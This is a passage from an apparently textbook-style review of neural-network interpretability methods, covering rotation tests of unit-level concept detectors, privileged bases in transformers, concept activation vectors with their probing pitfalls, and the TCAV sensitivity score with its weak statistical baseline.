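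In this argument, the researcher builds the reversal into g′ by hand. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training could learn this reversal. They took an AlexNet that was 50.3% accurate at recognising places, froze its layers up to the pooling step after conv5, and retrained the later layers from a new random start. Accuracy reached 51.9% without rotating the frozen activations and 51.7% with rotation.

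This is expected because the first retrained layer begins by taking weighted sums. If the weights W work well for the original activations, WQᵀ works equally well for the rotated ones. But the result does not hold for every network and every placement of the rotation. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), retraining the later layers of a small convolutional network failed to undo a random rotation, possibly because a rectifier can come between the rotation and the next set of weights. The rectifier would then set the negative rotated values to zero, and no later layer could recover them.

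### Two units turned by 45 degrees

A layer with two perfect detectors shows how rotation lowers the score. Suppose wheels and faces each cover 0.5% of all pixels and never overlap. The wheel unit outputs about 1 on wheels and 0 elsewhere, and the face unit does the same for faces. Each unit's mask also covers 0.5% of the pixels, so it matches the unit's concept exactly. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces the two units with their sum and difference, each scaled by 0.71.

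| Axis | Value on wheels | Value on faces | What the mask covers | Best IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel unit | 1 | 0 | All wheels | 1 |
| Face unit | 0 | 1 | All faces | 1 |
| Sum | 0.71 | 0.71 | Half the wheels, half the faces | 1/3 |
| Difference (wheel − face) | 0.71 | −0.71 | All wheels | 1 |

The sum is equally high on wheels and faces, which together cover 1% of the pixels. The mask covers only 0.5%, so if the activations vary a little at random, it will include about half of each concept. The mask and the wheels then share 0.25% of the pixels, and their union covers 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75%, so the IoU is 1/3. The difference is positive only on wheels and remains a perfect wheel detector, but the layer no longer has a good face detector.

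An IoU of 1/3 is far above the 0.04 cut-off, so mixing two perfect units would hardly affect the count, but mixing more would. If an axis adds up n such units with equal weights, its mask contains 1/n of each concept, and its IoU with any one of them is 1/(2n − 1). At n = 13 this is exactly 0.04, and the axis no longer counts as a detector. A randomly rotated axis in conv5 combines all 256 units, with weights that are typically about 1/16 in size. The largest weight is usually only slightly larger than the next few, so the mask is divided among strong examples of many concepts. Real units also start with an IoU well below 1, so much less mixing is needed to bring them below the cut-off.

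### Why the top images still look coherent

Suppose the wheel unit's activations reach 1.5 on a few close-ups of bicycles, while no face raises the face unit above 1.3. The images with the highest sum will all show wheels, and anyone looking at the top ten would call the axis a wheel detector. Further down, faces and wheels still mix in roughly equal numbers, and the IoU is still about 1/3. Top images come from the extreme end of an axis, where one concept or combination of concepts can easily dominate, while the mask also covers thousands of less extreme responses.

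For most of the concepts that Zhou and colleagues illustrate, the best unit beat the best rotated axis both in IoU and in how its top images looked. For heads, however, the rotated axis had top images that looked highly consistent, and only the IoU over the whole dataset showed that it was the worse detector. Szegedy and colleagues were therefore probably right that the strongest responses along a random direction tend to have something in common, but this does not mean that the direction matches a concept as well as a unit does.

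The two tests also differ in what counts as a concept. Szegedy and colleagues could describe a set of images in any words, whereas Bau and colleagues counted only matches with Broden's labels. They used the same labels for units and random directions, so the limited vocabulary alone cannot explain the 80% drop. The drop shows that units match these labels more often than random directions do, but it doesn't show whether what random directions represent is any less consistent.

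### Why units might be special

In a network that only takes weighted sums, units would have no special status. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that one can write the weights and activations of such a network in any basis. Rotating a layer's output and counter-rotating the next layer's weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so there is no reason for training to favor one set of axes over another.

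Functions that act on each unit separately remove this freedom. A rectifier, for example, turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If one first switches to the sum and difference axes, the vector becomes (0, 1.41), which the rectifier leaves unchanged, and switching back gives (1, −1) again. The result depends on the basis, so the choice of axes now affects what the network can compute. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes this as breaking the symmetry between directions, which favours features that line up with units. This effect comes from the function, which usually acts along the unit axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) treats alignment with units as one case of a more general effect, and tests whether activations cluster around whichever axes a layer's function singles out.

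Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, suggest that units that are often active alone should have clearer meanings than units that are usually active together with others. When the rectifier sets every unit but one to zero, that unit has to encode everything the layer still holds about the input. They found this pattern in a network that classifies small photographs. The more closely a unit's activity followed the average activity of the layer, the less similar its most exciting images were to each other.

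Researchers can also test whether units are special without using human labels. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares networks trained from different random starting weights by pairing each unit in one with a similar unit in the other. If the axes were arbitrary, randomly rotating one network would not affect how well the units pair up. The study applied gradual rotations like those of Bau and colleagues and found that the original axes matched better than chance, including between different architectures and training sets. This suggests that training tends to find some of the same axes each time, though it does not always find the same full set. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* concludes that the basis matters but that no single basis is necessary for a given accuracy.

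### The residual stream of a transformer

The residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a useful contrast because operations read from it and write to it only through linear maps. One could therefore rotate the stream and adjust the maps to compensate without changing the model's output. Given this, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, would have expected the stream's coordinates to be arbitrary, but earlier work had found some with values up to 20 times larger than any others. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found such outliers in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer.

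The effect was measured with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme. If the axes were arbitrary, each feature would spread over all the coordinates, and the values in an activation vector would look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

The model did not need these special axes. Elhage and colleagues adjusted a normalisation step so that it treated all directions alike, then rotated a trained model, and its performance barely changed. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and their residual streams had no outliers.

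Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the privileged basis to Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, which does not adjust step sizes separately, produced a small language model without a privileged basis.

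A coordinate in the residual stream can thus behave unusually for reasons unrelated to concepts, so unusual behaviour is not evidence that it has a meaning. Comparisons between language models suggest that the axes are partly arbitrary and partly shared. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that small transformers trained from different random starts learn features that agree only after a rotation. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared models with each other and with recordings of human brain activity. In nearly every comparison, the original axes matched better than randomly rotated ones but worse than the best axes the researchers could find.

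### What training contributes

The rotation test compares directions within a trained network, so it cannot show when or how the units became aligned with concepts. Bau and colleagues also scored an AlexNet at several points during training and found that detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each. They scored an AlexNet with random weights as a baseline, but they chart its detectors without stating a number. The detectors for objects and parts, at least, seem to be a product of training. Three more AlexNets, trained from different starting weights, ended up with similar numbers of detectors.

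The number and type of detectors also depend on how the network is trained. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread during training. Adding it to AlexNet raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets a network rotate its axes easily while it learns. This conjecture needs a further step, because it rescales units one at a time, whereas a rotation mixes them. Removing dropout, which switches off random units during training, led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and changed accuracy by no more than a percentage point.

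A useful control would be to rotate the activations of an untrained network. Even when the weights are random, a rectifier makes individual units differ from mixtures of units, for example by removing negative values, which most mixtures have. If rotation also removed a large share of an untrained network's detectors, some of the 80% drop would be due to the architecture rather than to training.

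### Directions chosen with more care

Random directions are a weak baseline for judging units. Several studies have instead used the structure of a layer's activations to choose directions, without concept labels, and have found some that seem clearer or more complete than units.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, looked for directions along which a single visual attribute changes. They first built an artificial layer of 28 filters that differed only in the spacing, angle and phase of the stripes they responded to, then tried four standard methods for summarising activations. Only independent component analysis (ICA) recovered all three attributes. Principal component analysis (PCA) missed the angle, and the other two methods produced nothing usable.

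In the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, 16 ICA directions included all seven attributes that Dey and colleagues expected from an earlier study of its units, such as stripe angle and green–red contrast. PCA missed two of them. In the second layer, ICA again found all seven and PCA missed one. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA does worse because it requires its directions to be perpendicular. If they are right, no single rotation of a layer could line up with every attribute, because the rotated axes are also perpendicular. However, Dey and colleagues judged the matches by looking at generated images with a list of expected attributes in mind, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias.

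In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) started from units that respond to several unrelated things. They took the 100 images that most strongly activated a unit in a late layer of Inception V3 and grouped them by how similar their activations were across the whole layer. Each group's average activation vector, scaled to length one, gave a new direction. For unit 35, which responded to both apples and sports scenes, the method produced one direction whose top images showed apples and another whose top images showed sports.

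Eight people checked the results by trying to pick out the one image that came from a different direction than the rest. They were right every time, and they agreed with the proposed labels in 97% of cases. As in the 2013 study, though, they saw only top images. The number of directions also depends on a setting the user chooses. One value splits a unit that responds to underwater scenes into "coral" and "scuba divers", while another leaves it as a single concept.

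Klindt and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They used K-means, a method that sorts data into a chosen number of groups, to divide the activations of an early ResNet-50 layer into 256 groups, and took the centre of each group as a direction. This gave them as many directions as units. They scored each unit and direction by the visual similarity of the five images that activated it most, as measured by another image network. The K-means directions scored higher than the units and the directions from PCA, ICA and a sparse autoencoder.

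Some of the directions' advantage was built in, because k-means groups images with similar activations, so the top images for a group tend to look alike. But the directions also did better than units on a harder test, in which a program had to predict which of two images would activate a unit or direction more. They still did better when Klindt and colleagues drew the images from the middle of the activation range. The advantage was largest when the program compared images by colour and smallest when it compared them by category, which is the kind of concept people usually want to name.

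They also added the units together in pairs. Most sums were less clear than the clearer of the two units, as expected from the rotation test, but a good fraction were clearer than either unit. So an average direction can be less clear than a unit even though some directions are clearer, and a test that draws directions at random will mostly find the less clear ones.

A direction can be clearer than a unit even if the network has not learned it. When Klindt and colleagues repeated their analysis on an untrained network, the K-means directions were already clearer than the units, so part of the advantage of well-chosen directions comes from the images and the architecture. Before training, colour predicted well which images would excite a unit or direction, and after training, category predicted it better. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*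 (2025) reports a related problem in language models. Even so, much of the field has turned away from units, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a shift in vision research towards learned dictionaries with many more directions than the layer has units.

None of this contradicts the 80% drop, because a random direction in a large layer is a poor match for almost any concept. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given concept's direction is typically about 1/16 in size, and even the closest of 256 random directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2. Units with a cosine of 0.5 to the directions that best match their concepts would therefore easily beat a random rotation, although each would be 60 degrees away from the best match.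 Measuring how far units fall short would require fitting a direction to each concept's examples and scoring it in the same way as the units.

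## Finding a direction from examples of a concept

Researchers with labelled examples of a concept can fit a direction to it instead of searching among units or random directions. Kim and colleagues call such a direction a concept activation vector, or CAV. Fitting one takes a few dozen pictures and almost never fails, but finding out what the fitted direction represents is hard.

### The procedure

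To fit a CAV for "striped" in a chosen layer, a researcher does the following.

1. Collect positive examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and negative examples, usually random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the layer's activation vector h for each picture.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart.
4. Take the classifier's weights w, scaled to length one, as the CAV.

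The classifier's boundary consists of the points where its score, w·h + b, is zero. For any two points h and h′ on the boundary, w·(h − h′) = 0. The CAV, w, is therefore perpendicular ("normal") to the boundary, and the score rises fastest in the direction of w.

In a convolutional layer, Kim and colleagues join the grids from all channels into one long vector. The classifier then learns a separate weight for each channel at each position, whereas the rotation test used the same weights at every position.

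### One unit or a combination

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared fitted directions with the best single unit. For each concept, they learned a weight for every channel in a layer so that the weighted combination outlined the concept's annotated pixels. They then compared the combination's score with that of the best single channel. Combinations generally scored higher, and for colours they scored up to four times as high.

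A single unit is a combination with one non-zero weight, so a well-fitted combination cannot do worse than a single unit on the images used to fit it. A fair comparison requires other images. Network Dissection's scoring also disadvantages single units most on colours, because a unit's small, fixed-size mask can cover only a fraction of the area a colour fills. If single channels were scored this way, some of the fourfold gain would come from the scoring. Fong and Vedaldi also warned that looking only at the strongest responses favours cases that are easy to interpret.

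### Why a good classifier can point the wrong way

Most researchers fit CAVs with logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable, or with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets. A simpler method subtracts the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) argue for this method in *Navigating Neural Space* and call the result a pattern-CAV. They derive it by predicting each unit's activation hᵢ from the label t, instead of the label from the activations, and using the slope, cov(hᵢ, t)/var(t). When t is 0 or 1, the slope equals the difference between the unit's average activations in the two sets.

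The two approaches can disagree even with perfect data. Suppose unit A outputs stripes plus brightness, and unit B outputs brightness alone.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, dark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Striped, bright | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain, dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, bright | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding stripes to a picture raises A by 1 and leaves B unchanged, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). The difference of means recovers it exactly: (1.5, 0.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 0). A classifier cannot use A alone, because A is 1 for both the striped dark picture and the plain bright one. It has to subtract B to cancel the brightness, and the boundary with the widest gap is perpendicular to (0.71, −0.71), which is 45 degrees away from the concept's direction. The classifier's direction detects stripes better, but moving along it also lowers B. If later layers use B to distinguish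 day from night, a researcher who changes the activations this way will mistake an effect of brightness for an effect of stripes.

Pahde and colleagues prove a general version for two units. The concept shifts only the first unit, each unit has its own noise with variance σ², and both share a further noise with variance 1 along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). The best weight on the second unit, relative to the first, is then

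−sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ).

At τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, this is −0.83, so the classifier's direction is about 40 degrees away from the concept's. If the extra noise affects only one of the units, the weight is zero and the direction is correct. Classifiers are also sensitive to scale. If a unit's outputs double, the concept's effect on that unit doubles, and so does the corresponding entry in the difference of means, but unpenalised logistic regression halves the unit's weight.

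To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues used concepts whose true directions they could measure. They stamped a date onto some skin photographs, brightened some hand X-rays, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. For each pair of matching pictures, one with the concept and one without, they took the change in activations as the true direction. They then averaged the cosine between a CAV and these directions over all the pairs. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network, for all three datasets, this average was higher for the difference of means than for the SVM's weights, though the SVM was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it. The comparison favours the difference of means, because each "true" direction is also a difference between activations with and without the concept. That difference is still the right target for anyone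 who wants to know what adding the concept does to the layer.

The choice of estimator also affected attempts to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues retrained the skin network with a penalty on sensitivity along the fitted timestamp direction. The share of the network's evidence that came from the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 54–60% with the classifiers' directions. In two other architectures, no direction lowered this share by more than three percentage points. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifiers when the aim is only to detect whether a concept is present.

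### Why a separating direction always exists

A line can separate three points in a plane however they are labelled, unless the points all lie on one line. With four points, some labellings can't be separated, such as when opposite corners of a square share a label. Each extra dimension allows one more point. A network's layer often has far more dimensions than a researcher has pictures, so some direction will usually separate the pictures even if their labels are arbitrary.

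Suppose there are 100 pictures and a layer that outputs d numbers, with d above 100. Give each picture a label tᵢ of +1 or −1, chosen by any rule or by tossing a coin. A direction separates the labels perfectly if

w·hᵢ = tᵢ for i = 1, …, 100.

These 100 equations with d unknowns have a solution for every choice of labels unless some activation vector is an exact weighted sum of the others, which almost never happens with so many dimensions. Finding a direction that perfectly separates the training pictures is therefore no evidence that the layer encodes the concept.

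In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted CAVs for 148 kinds of object in a late layer of ResNet50, using 50 positive and 50 negative pictures for each. Logistic regression separated the training pictures perfectly every time. At the standard image size, that layer outputs about 100,000 numbers per picture. Adding any vector perpendicular to all 100 activation vectors to w doesn't change the training scores, so the examples leave w undetermined in almost all dimensions.

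When the examples allow more than one direction, the training algorithm determines which one is found. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest gap, as an SVM does, whereas Adam arrives at noticeably different weights. Without a penalty on large weights, logistic regression has no best solution on separable data, because doubling the weights always improves the fit, so only the direction of w is meaningful.

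Kim and colleagues warned that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce a concept activation vector (CAV). Researchers therefore usually judge a CAV by its accuracy on held-out examples, where a probe trained on random labels will be right about half the time.

### Control tasks

Held-out accuracy is less reassuring for text, where the same words occur in both the training and the test examples. A probe for parts of speech can learn that "walk" is a verb by memorising the word, without using anything that the network has worked out about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve in this way. They gave each distinct word a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "walk" might always count as a pronoun. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels and defined

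selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that were about as accurate. Probes with similar accuracy on different representations could also differ in selectivity. For example, probes on the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, predicted parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random representation, but were much more selective.

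Later work questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random labels remove the ambiguity that makes real language difficult. A lookup table with no learned weights can solve the control task by returning the label each word had in training and guessing the most common label for new words. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label covers a fifth of them, the table is right 96% of the time. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially when the experimenters replaced the trained model with a random one, so it also depends on how well the model's activations identify each word, and a better representation can lower a probe's selectivity.

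Researchers still compare a probe's performance on real labels with its performance on random ones. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) does this for part-of-speech tags, and Barez and colleagues present the comparison as a baseline for probes, taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That conclusion seems too strong, because random labels break the link between the activations and everything that accompanies the concept, as well as the concept itself. A horse probe that relied entirely on grass would do well on real labels and badly on random ones, so it would count as highly selective.

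### Horse probes that never saw a horse

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested whether held-out accuracy could detect this kind of mistake. They first trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse". They then ran it on more pictures without horses until it had wrongly labelled 50 of them "horse". They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures without horses, and tested both probes on 100 pictures with horses and 100 without.

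The second probes, whose training pictures never contained the concept, were right 74% of the time across the 148 concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine between the two directions for each concept was 0.62, whereas two random directions in a layer that large would typically have a cosine of about 0.003. Even the CAVs for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of only 0.44.

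Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that accompany the concept. However, the high cosine between the two directions is partly a result of how the false positives were selected. They are pictures that score highly along the first direction, so a second direction that separates them from ordinary pictures is bound to resemble it. The selection also passes on some information about horses, because the first probe was trained on pictures of horses. Some false positives may share real features of the concept too, as a cow's legs and coat resemble a horse's. Still, a user who saw an accuracy of 74% would have had no reason to suspect that the second probe was trained without pictures of horses.

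The second direction can also help to clean up the first. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the shared component,

v_cleaned = v − (v·u)u,

where v is the ordinary CAV and u the one fitted to false positives. They then generated synthetic pictures that matched each direction as closely as possible. For "car", the pictures for v contained vegetation and stretches of road, which were much less prominent in those for v_cleaned.

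### Measuring alignment

For a more direct test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the usual backgrounds of the test pictures with random pictures that did not contain the concept. They called a probe's accuracy on these altered pictures "hard accuracy". They also split each probe's score into contributions from different positions in the picture, and measured how much of the positive contribution came from inside the object's outline.

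They compared five ways of fitting a direction. Two were logistic regression and the difference of means. The third produced "segmentation" directions, whose contributions at each position had to match the object's outline. "Mixed" directions averaged the classifier and segmentation directions, and "joint" directions were trained to classify and segment at once. They also fitted a pooled version of each, which sums each channel's activations over the whole picture and learns one weight per channel.

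| Direction (unpooled → pooled) | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83% → 85% | 55% → 57% | 16% → 19% |
| Difference of means | 80% → 82% | 54% → 54% | 14% → 16% |
| Segmentation | 63% → 73% | 59% → 61% | 23% → 23% |
| Mixed | 83% → 85% | 57% → 59% | 19% → 21% |
| Joint | 82% → 82% | 54% → 55% | 15% → 15% |

Without the usual background, ordinary probes were right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the editing, because an object pasted into an unrelated scene looks unlike the training pictures. But the segmentation directions lost far less accuracy on the same edited pictures, so much of the drop must come from the probes' reliance on the background. The figures for evidence inside the object are more useful for comparing methods than for judging one method alone, since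 evidence spread evenly over a picture would give a figure equal to the share of the picture the object covers.

The difference of means had the lowest hard accuracy, although it came closest to the true direction in Pahde and colleagues' tests. The two results concern different problems. In the striped example, brightness varied independently of stripes, so it cancelled out of the averages. If nearly all the striped pictures had been bright, the difference of means would have included brightness. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that when a background feature appears in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception hardly changes the average, but a classifier can learn from it. Accordingly, more examples improved the classifier and segmentation directions but did little for the difference of means.

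A third measure tests whether changes that should not affect the concept move the activations along the CAV. If a change to the picture, such as flipping it or replacing its background, alters the activations by Δ, then

robustness = 1 − average of |v·Δ| / ‖Δ‖.

Ordinary probes scored 0.989 for flips and 0.938 for new backgrounds, where 1 is perfect. Even a random direction in 100,000 dimensions would score about 0.997, because almost any two directions in a large layer are nearly perpendicular. By this measure, their CAVs were about 25 times as sensitive to the background as a random direction would be.

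Pooling helped on most measures, partly because a probe with one weight per channel has less opportunity to treat parts of the picture separately. Without pooling, the directions for "building" often relied on the upper corners, probably as a sign of open sky, and the pooled directions did this much less. Training on outlines also helped, but the segmentation directions tended to follow textures, such as shiny metal for cars, and missed other features that distinguish the object. No method produced a fully aligned direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also suggest that the later layers, which researchers often choose because probes are most accurate there, may give worse alignment.

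### The negatives define the concept too

A classifier learns whatever separates the two sets, so the same photographs of stripes can give different directions depending on what they are contrasted with. Kim and colleagues use this in relative CAVs. To isolate stripes from texture in general, they contrast striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones.

The effect is less welcome when it is unplanned. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2023) found that CAVs are sensitive to the choice of dataset. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) cites this finding, then examines the negative examples separately in a network the researchers trained to recognise melanoma. Their concepts included signs dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels, and they fitted each CAV to 70 pictures.

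With random skin pictures as negatives, the CAVs for these medical signs were right only 50–65% of the time. Using pictures that experts had marked as lacking the sign raised this to 60–75%, but it also changed what the directions represented. The CAV for regular blood vessels now had a positive cosine (0.11) only with the CAV for its opposite, irregular blood vessels. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this is because the two concepts shared a set of negatives. Both classifiers could succeed by detecting blood vessels of any kind, without learning whether they were regular. The similarity disappeared with random negatives. Contrasting regular vessels directly with irregular ones, as in a relative CAV, would at least force the classifier to learn that distinction.

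### Other layers, other concepts, other positions

Nicolson and colleagues also tested three assumptions that people often make about a fitted direction.

One is that the CAVs for "striped" in two layers are the same concept at different stages. Let f be the network's computation from the earlier layer to the later one, and v₁ and v₂ the two CAVs. If they were equivalent, adding v₁ early would have the same effect as adding v₂ later:

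f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂ for every input.

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats at intervals of exactly v₁, which a network is unlikely to learn. In ResNet-50, the two sides differed less for "striped" CAVs than for CAVs fitted to random pictures, but they still differed when the researchers searched directly for the best-fitting v₂. Probes for "striped" were over 96% accurate in every layer tested, so high accuracy does not rule out the difference. Each layer's CAV seems to represent a somewhat different version of the concept, and tests of a prediction's sensitivity to the concept can give opposite results in different layers.

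Another assumption is that a CAV represents only the concept in its label. To test this, Nicolson and colleagues trained three networks on generated pictures of simple shapes. Colour and shape were independent in the first set of pictures. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, red and triangular always occurred together. The cosine between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs rose from one network to the next, and in the third it was almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept. Nicolson and colleagues call such concepts entangled. Better fitting may not separate them, because training does not require a network to encode two concepts separately if they always occur together. Concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosines, so the "red" CAV also represented "not blue" and "not green".

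The last assumption is that a CAV represents the concept wherever it appears in the picture. To test this, one can arrange the CAV's weights back into the layer's grid and compute their overall size at each position. When all the example pictures had stripes on the left, the weights were large on the left and close to zero on the right. In the melanoma network, the CAV for dark borders had large weights only along the top edge. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the probe more accurate, but the weights were still uneven across positions.

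### Checks for a fitted direction

Before naming a direction after a concept, a researcher can check at least the following.

- **Accuracy.** The probe should predict the concept on new pictures much better than probes trained on random labels do.
- **Stability.** Refitting with other examples, and especially other negatives, should give nearly the same direction.
- **Unusual cases.** The probe should still work on horses at the beach, and should not respond to empty pastures.
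- **Related concepts.** The cosines with other CAVs should make sense, so that opposites are not each other's closest match.
- **Position.** The evidence should come from the parts of the picture where the concept is.

Researchers can also check a direction by looking at the inputs it responds to. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" CAV, and the top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that the CAV responded to business clothing. Top-ranked pictures can miss subtler problems. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found them less useful for exposing background cues than synthetic pictures or maps of where the evidence came from. They also note that researchers rarely inspect directions fitted to a chosen concept, because these directions already have labels, which encourages confirmation bias. Directions found without labels get more scrutiny because researchers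 have to work out what they mean.

These checks can rule out part of a planned analysis. In the melanoma network, Nicolson and colleagues rejected the CAVs for medical signs with both sets of negatives, because one set gave poor accuracy and the other gave directions that did not match their labels. The CAVs for possible distractions, such as rulers and dark corners, were 80–90% accurate, and in earlier layers the weights for dark corners were concentrated in the corners. They could therefore test whether the diagnosis was sensitive to a ruler in the photograph, but not whether it was sensitive to the signs a dermatologist would look for.

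## Testing whether a prediction is sensitive to a concept direction

Kim and colleagues fitted CAVs to test whether a concept, such as stripes, affects a prediction, such as "zebra". Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), measures whether moving a zebra picture's activations slightly along the "striped" direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". This is simple to measure, but it is harder to decide what score a meaningless direction would get, and most later criticism of TCAV concerns this baseline.

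### From a derivative to a score

Let h be the activation vector of a picture x, v the CAV, and g(h) the network's output for "zebra" before it converts its outputs to probabilities (the logit). The picture's sensitivity to the concept is the rate at which g changes as h moves along v:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [g(h + εv) − g(h)] / ε = ∇g(h)·v

The gradient ∇g(h) contains the slope of the output with respect to each unit. A step of εv changes unit i by εvᵢ, which changes the output by about εvᵢ times that unit's slope. Adding up these changes and dividing by ε gives ∇g(h)·v.

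The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures with positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

Suppose a layer has two units, the "striped" CAV is (0.8, 0.6), and there are four zebra pictures.

| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.0 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| C | (0.01, 0) | 0.008 |
| D | (−2, −1) | −2.2 |

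Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75, even though the average sensitivity is negative (−0.12). Picture C counts as much as picture A because only the sign matters. People usually read a score near 1 as a positive influence, a score near 0 as a negative one, and 0.5 as no consistent influence. But a concept with no effect on any picture would also score 0, because a sensitivity of exactly zero isn't positive.

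The score measures the effect of very small steps from real pictures. It does not show what the network would do without the direction, which researchers test by removing it.

### The original validation

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others, such as a high score for the concept "female" in the class "apron", suggested bias. These results are weak evidence that TCAV works, because nobody knew what the two networks relied on.

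Kim and colleagues therefore trained four networks for which they could estimate how much each relied on the picture or the caption. The training pictures showed zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption at the bottom. For the first network, the caption always named the object. For the other three, a random word replaced the correct one in a set share of the pictures. Each network could learn from the picture, the caption or both. They tested the networks on pictures without captions, where accuracy would stay high only if a network had relied on the picture. For each class, they then fitted one CAV to the pictures and another to the captions, using images in which all the pixels outside the caption were shuffled.

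The scores followed this estimate. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the picture's score was high in each. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the picture's score rose as the captions became less reliable. Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge which concept was more important using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

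TCAV can therefore show which of two prominent concepts matters more. However, the "picture" CAV for cabs was fitted to pictures of cabs, so a network that recognises cabs by sight would almost certainly have positive sensitivity to it. The experiment also did not measure how often irrelevant concepts get high scores.

A result from the diabetic retinopathy network is more persuasive in one respect, because an unexpected score matched a real error. A type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade of the disease had a fairly high score for the mildest grade, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate.

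### The t-test against 0.5

To screen out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues refit each one many times, typically 500, keeping the concept pictures and drawing new random pictures each time. They then apply a t-test to the scores:

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)

The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the score averages exactly 0.5 over all possible sets of random pictures. Kim and colleagues report that the test correctly ruled out some CAVs, such as one for "dotted" that had a high score for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet. But the test can fail in two ways.

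The first is easiest to see in the last hidden layer, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, g(h) = w·h + b. The gradient is then w for every picture, so every picture has the same sensitivity, w·v. The score is therefore 1 if w·v is positive and 0 otherwise, even when v is a random direction.

Refitting doesn't solve this. Suppose someone calls 50 random photographs a "concept" and uses the difference of means to fit a direction that separates them from 50 other random photographs. The score is 1 if the "concept" photographs have a higher average logit than the others, and 0 if not. Each refit keeps the "concept" photographs and draws a new random set to compare them with, so the mean score over many refits is the share of random sets with a lower average logit than the "concept" set. Because the "concept" set is also random, this share is equally likely to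 fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 refits, a t-test at the usual 5% level finds a significant difference from 0.5 unless the share is between about 0.46 and 0.54, so this meaningless concept would be significant about 91% of the time.

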